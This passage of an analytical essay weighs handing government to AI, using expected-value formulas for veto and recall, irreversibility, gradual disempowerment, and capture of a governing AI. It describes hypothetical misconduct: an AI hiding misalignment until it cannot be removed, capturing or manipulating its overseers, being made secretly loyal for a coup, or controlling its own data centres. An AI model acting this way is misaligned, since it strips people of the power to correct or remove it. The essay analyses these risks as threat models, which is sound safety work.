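The same calculation weighs against a human veto over housing permits or tax refunds, where wrongly refusing one does roughly as much harm as wrongly granting it. It supports a veto over decisions that people could not undo, such as releasing a genetically altered insect, abolishing a court or giving a new AI command of the army. If the proposal is sound, a few months' delay does fairly little harm. But for some very important decisions, a mistaken veto could be as harmful as a mistaken approval. Blocking the right response to a fast-moving pandemic could kill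 as many people as allowing the wrong one, and a country that refuses to defend itself may not be able to reverse that choice later.

Decisions that pass the test are also fairly rare, so reviewers could spend weeks on each one, which should make their objections more accurate. On some questions, people's objections are part of what makes a decision bad. If most of a town would rather have a school than the road the AI has chosen, their preference is a reason to build the school. Adelstein would answer that people object most to the moral advice they most need, for example about wild animals. If reviewers objected to 60% of sound decisions about animals and 60% of bad ones, their objections would not help identify the bad ones.

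All this assumes that the AI is aligned and seldom errs. Suppose instead that half its decisions are bad. Objections would then be right about 86% of the time, and reviewers would object to 35% of all decisions instead of 10.5%. A veto is therefore much more useful under a bad ruler than under a good one, where it adds little. A sudden rise in objections could also warn people that their ruler is bad, but the warning would come too late if the AI behaved well until they could no longer remove it.

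### What a power of recall is worth

Blocking decisions one at a time is a weak defence against a ruler that is bad at heart. People would also want a power of recall. Let G be the gain from AI rule if the AI is good, m the chance that it isn't, L the loss in that case, and r the chance that people would take power back in time to avoid the loss. Handing over is then worth

(1 − m)G − m(1 − r)L.

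Suppose a good AI would bring a gain of 10, a bad one would bring a loss of 1,000, and the chance that the AI is bad is 2%. If r, the chance of recall, is 0.5, handing over power has an expected value of −0.2, so people should refuse. The expected value is +1.8 if r is 0.6 and −10.2 if recall is impossible. The break-even value of r is 0.51, but it rises to 0.81 if the chance of a bad AI is 5%.

To take power back in time, people must notice the problem and then manage to remove the AI. If they have a 60% chance of noticing, they then need an 85% chance of removing it just to reach 0.51. The chance of noticing depends on oversight bandwidth, and people who can examine 1.8% of an AI's decisions may notice too late. The chance of removing it depends on whether the AI controls the things people would need to do so, such as the police and the payment system. *Handoff* (2026), a page on the forum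 LessWrong, mentions researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument for handing over to the least capable AIs that can do the job, because they are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. They would presumably also be easier to remove, though G would be smaller.

The formula overstates the value of recall in one respect, because it ignores the chance that people will remove a good AI by mistake. If that chance were 20%, the gain would shrink by a fifth, and handing over power would be worth −0.16 even with r at 0.6. People therefore need to be able to tell a bad ruler from a good but unpopular one.

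G is also easy to exaggerate, because it measures how much better AI rule would be than human rule, and human governments could have AI advisers. If advice alone secured 8 of the 10 points, G would be only 2, and r would have to be above 0.9. G would be far larger, however, if human rule was likely to end in nuclear war. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) adds that a more capable agent faces different problems from those its principal would have faced. A somewhat misaligned AI might be worth trusting if it opened up much better options, such as cures no human government could have pursued. But an AI with more options also has more ways to do harm, so L may grow along with G.

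People also don't have to decide at once. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own. *Metis AI* (2026) explains that a calculation leaves this value out if it treats the choice as a single event.

Suppose waiting five years reduces the gain from 10 to 9, but allows tests that would expose half of all bad AIs without failing any good ones. With r at 0.6, handing over power after the tests is worth 4.82, compared with 1.8 now. With r at 0.9, waiting barely helps (7.82 compared with 7.80), because people could correct most mistakes afterwards. Waiting is therefore most valuable when power is hard to take back. If the tests can't tell good AIs from bad ones, waiting only reduces the gain, and with r at 0.6 handing over power later is worth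 0.82 instead of 1.8.

### Whether AI rule would be harder to undo

Critics of AI rule worry about lock-in, meaning arrangements that later generations cannot change. Adelstein argues that people have locked in harmful institutions too, and that values will change over the centuries whoever rules. Preventing that change, he says, would require fixing today's values permanently, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on everyone after them. He would rather have AIs that keep reflecting, and he notes that current models, when asked, seem more worried about lock-in than most people are.

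The comparison with human institutions is a good reply to the claim that human rule is automatically reversible. But people have been able to remove human rulers mostly because those rulers grew old, quarrelled with their allies or needed soldiers who stopped obeying. A superior AI ruler might have none of these weaknesses. It could also reflect on its values while remaining very firm about who should apply them.

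Good intentions may not make an AI easier to remove from power. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI that is certain of its goal and of its competence to pursue it. Such an AI has nothing to learn from a veto, so the possibility of one only makes success less likely. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to destroy the people who hold the veto. But it could make itself indispensable or influence them so that they never want to use the veto, perhaps without harming anyone.

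Even if influencing the overseers harmed them, an AI that added up everyone's welfare would give that harm very little weight. On Clark's simplest assumptions, the AI gains by capturing the overseers if doing so secures a larger share of the goal than the overseers' share of the population. With 500 overseers in a country of 50 million, the threshold is 0.001%. This is an argument for giving the power of recall to all voters instead of a small committee, though doing so would not stop an AI from making the whole country dependent on it.

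Clark's conclusion reverses if the AI is unsure of its goal or expects people to correct its mistakes, because the AI then has its own reason to preserve the veto. Adelstein's reflective AI seems to fit this description, since it would keep questioning its values. But Adelstein also expects people to resist the most important moral truths. An AI that agreed with him would treat their objections as a sign of prejudice and learn little from them.

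Some AIs might give power back unprompted once the original danger had passed. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, also imagines an AI that discovers it is misaligned but is honest enough to say so and step down. This is possible, but it would be unwise to raise r much because of it.

Human rule may also become harder to undo. According to *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises research on how a small group could seize power, new rulers could use AI to replace striking workers and, later, even their own supporters. This would remove many of the weaknesses that have brought down dictators. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill describes preventing autocracy as a key way to keep humanity's options open. Adelstein's comparison is therefore stronger when the alternative to AI rule is a human dictator with an AI police force than when it is a democracy that still depends on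 its citizens.

There are also reasons to want a handover that people cannot reverse. Forethought's summary of Adelstein's podcast interview mentions the option of tying ourselves to the mast, as Odysseus did to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Kokotajlo gives a practical example in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. The United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, but neither can trust the other's future leaders. They could both trust suitably trained AIs to enforce the agreement. If either country could recall those AIs, the promise would be no more reliable than an ordinary treaty. But a permanent treaty on one subject requires a far smaller handover than permanent AI rule, and people could keep the power of recall over everything else.

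### Losing power without a handover

People could also lose the ability to take power back before they had formally given any away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how, arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens.

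If AI does most of the work, much of this dependence disappears. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because competition pushes companies and ministries to give that work to AI. Citizens may still vote, but a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labor, and AI police could predict a protest and prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution may be unable to make up for the failure of another. Suppose citizens lose economic power, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. This protects people from poverty, but they lose some political power because the government no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments.

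In the formula, r falls a little with every job and office that passes to AI, even though the law on recall stays the same. A country might start with an 80% chance of removing a bad AI and have only a 20% chance thirty years later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. A country whose citizens have little influence today might therefore still recover, as long as they have the means to do so.

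A switch that turns the AI off may not be enough for people to take back power, a point GideonF (2025) makes in the title of *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*. If an AI runs the hospitals, the power grid and the food supply, using the switch could shut down services people depend on. A reader of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argued that truly corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would help a great deal, since people could order it to hand jobs and skills back to them over several years. But they would still have to agree to do this while their competitors kept relying on AI.

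The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone could lose power in this way if the AIs were aligned. It argues that people would still own the companies, so they would receive the profits even if wages disappeared, and they could tax any income that AIs earned. Truthful AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to lose control, and the leaders of a few countries and companies should be able to agree on a way to stop it. The reply concludes that the convincing versions of the story depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding power. It also says that handing control to aligned AI might be very good, and that people can deal with problems as they appear.

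The point about ownership is persuasive, but a small group of owners keeping control of AI would not give the public the power to remove it. If 1,000 people in a country could remove the AI and the other 50 million could not, humanity as a whole would not have lost power, but nearly everyone in that country would have. Dealing with problems as they appear is reasonable while people still have the means to do so, but less reasonable if the problem is the loss of those means.

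Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories include feedback that worsens society's slide towards disaster but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised resistance and changing opinions of the technology. Jedlička predicts serious conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they expect. The public quarrel between AI companies in November 2026 is a small example. History supports this criticism, but most of the evidence comes from a time when the economy needed the protesters. Resistance is therefore much more likely to work early, while AI still depends on human workers and voters, than after it has replaced them.

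### Capturing the AI

A second way for recall to fail is that somebody retrains the AI, however virtuous it was, and uses it to stay in power.

*AI-enabled coups* warns that an AI could also be secretly loyal to one person or group from the start. One compromised system could pass that loyalty on to many others, since developers can derive a workforce of AIs from a few originals. The greatest danger comes from the leaders of AI projects, though officials and foreign governments could plant such loyalties too. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* adds that people plotting a coup would probably try to pressure, win over or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI. If that AI also governed the country, the plotters could take power by controlling it, without seizing parliament or the television station.

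Even a small annual risk adds up. If someone had a 1% chance of capturing the AI each year, the chance of it happening within 30 years would be about 26%. Testing the AI carefully before the handover would not reduce this risk, because the AI in power after a capture would no longer be the one that passed the test.

Protecting a governing AI against capture can also make it harder to take power back from it. If nobody can alter the AI, nobody can capture or correct it. If one office can alter it within an hour, that office is the obvious target for a coup. Separating the power to stop the AI from the power to change it would partly solve this problem. Each of several independent bodies could have the power to suspend the AI, while retraining it would require all of them to agree. Someone who captured one body could then interrupt the government but could not take it over. This works only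 if people keep the ability to govern, because the country has to manage without the AI during a suspension.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

Governments and companies may not hand over power in the order that these calculations recommend. Kokotajlo's group expects most of the people running powerful AI programmes to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo describes a possible "worst of both worlds" in which superhuman AIs control their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves, so they could seize power if they wanted to, yet people still insist on approving decisions that the AIs would make better and faster.

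The formula shows why this would be a bad combination. The risk begins when the AI is trusted, because it can then take over, but much of the gain comes only when the AI makes the decisions. With the earlier figures and r at 0.6, handing over both trust and decisions is worth +1.8. If all of the gain depends on the AI making the decisions, handing over trust alone has the same expected loss of 8 and no gain.

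That is a reason to delay trust, but only a weak reason to hurry the decisions. People who stay involved may notice signs of trouble they would have missed, which raises r. They may also have good reason not to let an honest AI decide everything if its long-term goals differ from theirs. Kokotajlo recognises this second point and says his group isn't confident in the forecast.

The first half of the forecast is more worrying than the second, because a government that trusts a bad AI too soon may have no later chance to correct the mistake, while one that is slow to hand over decisions can speed up later. Trusting an AI too soon is also easier to overlook. Kokotajlo says he wants separate words for the two kinds of handover partly because of the reply he expects when he warns that a plan hands over to AI dangerously early. He expects people to say that the AI is still in the data centre and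 that humans still make all the important decisions. Both statements could be true of an AI that already controlled the data centre's security and was designing its own successor.
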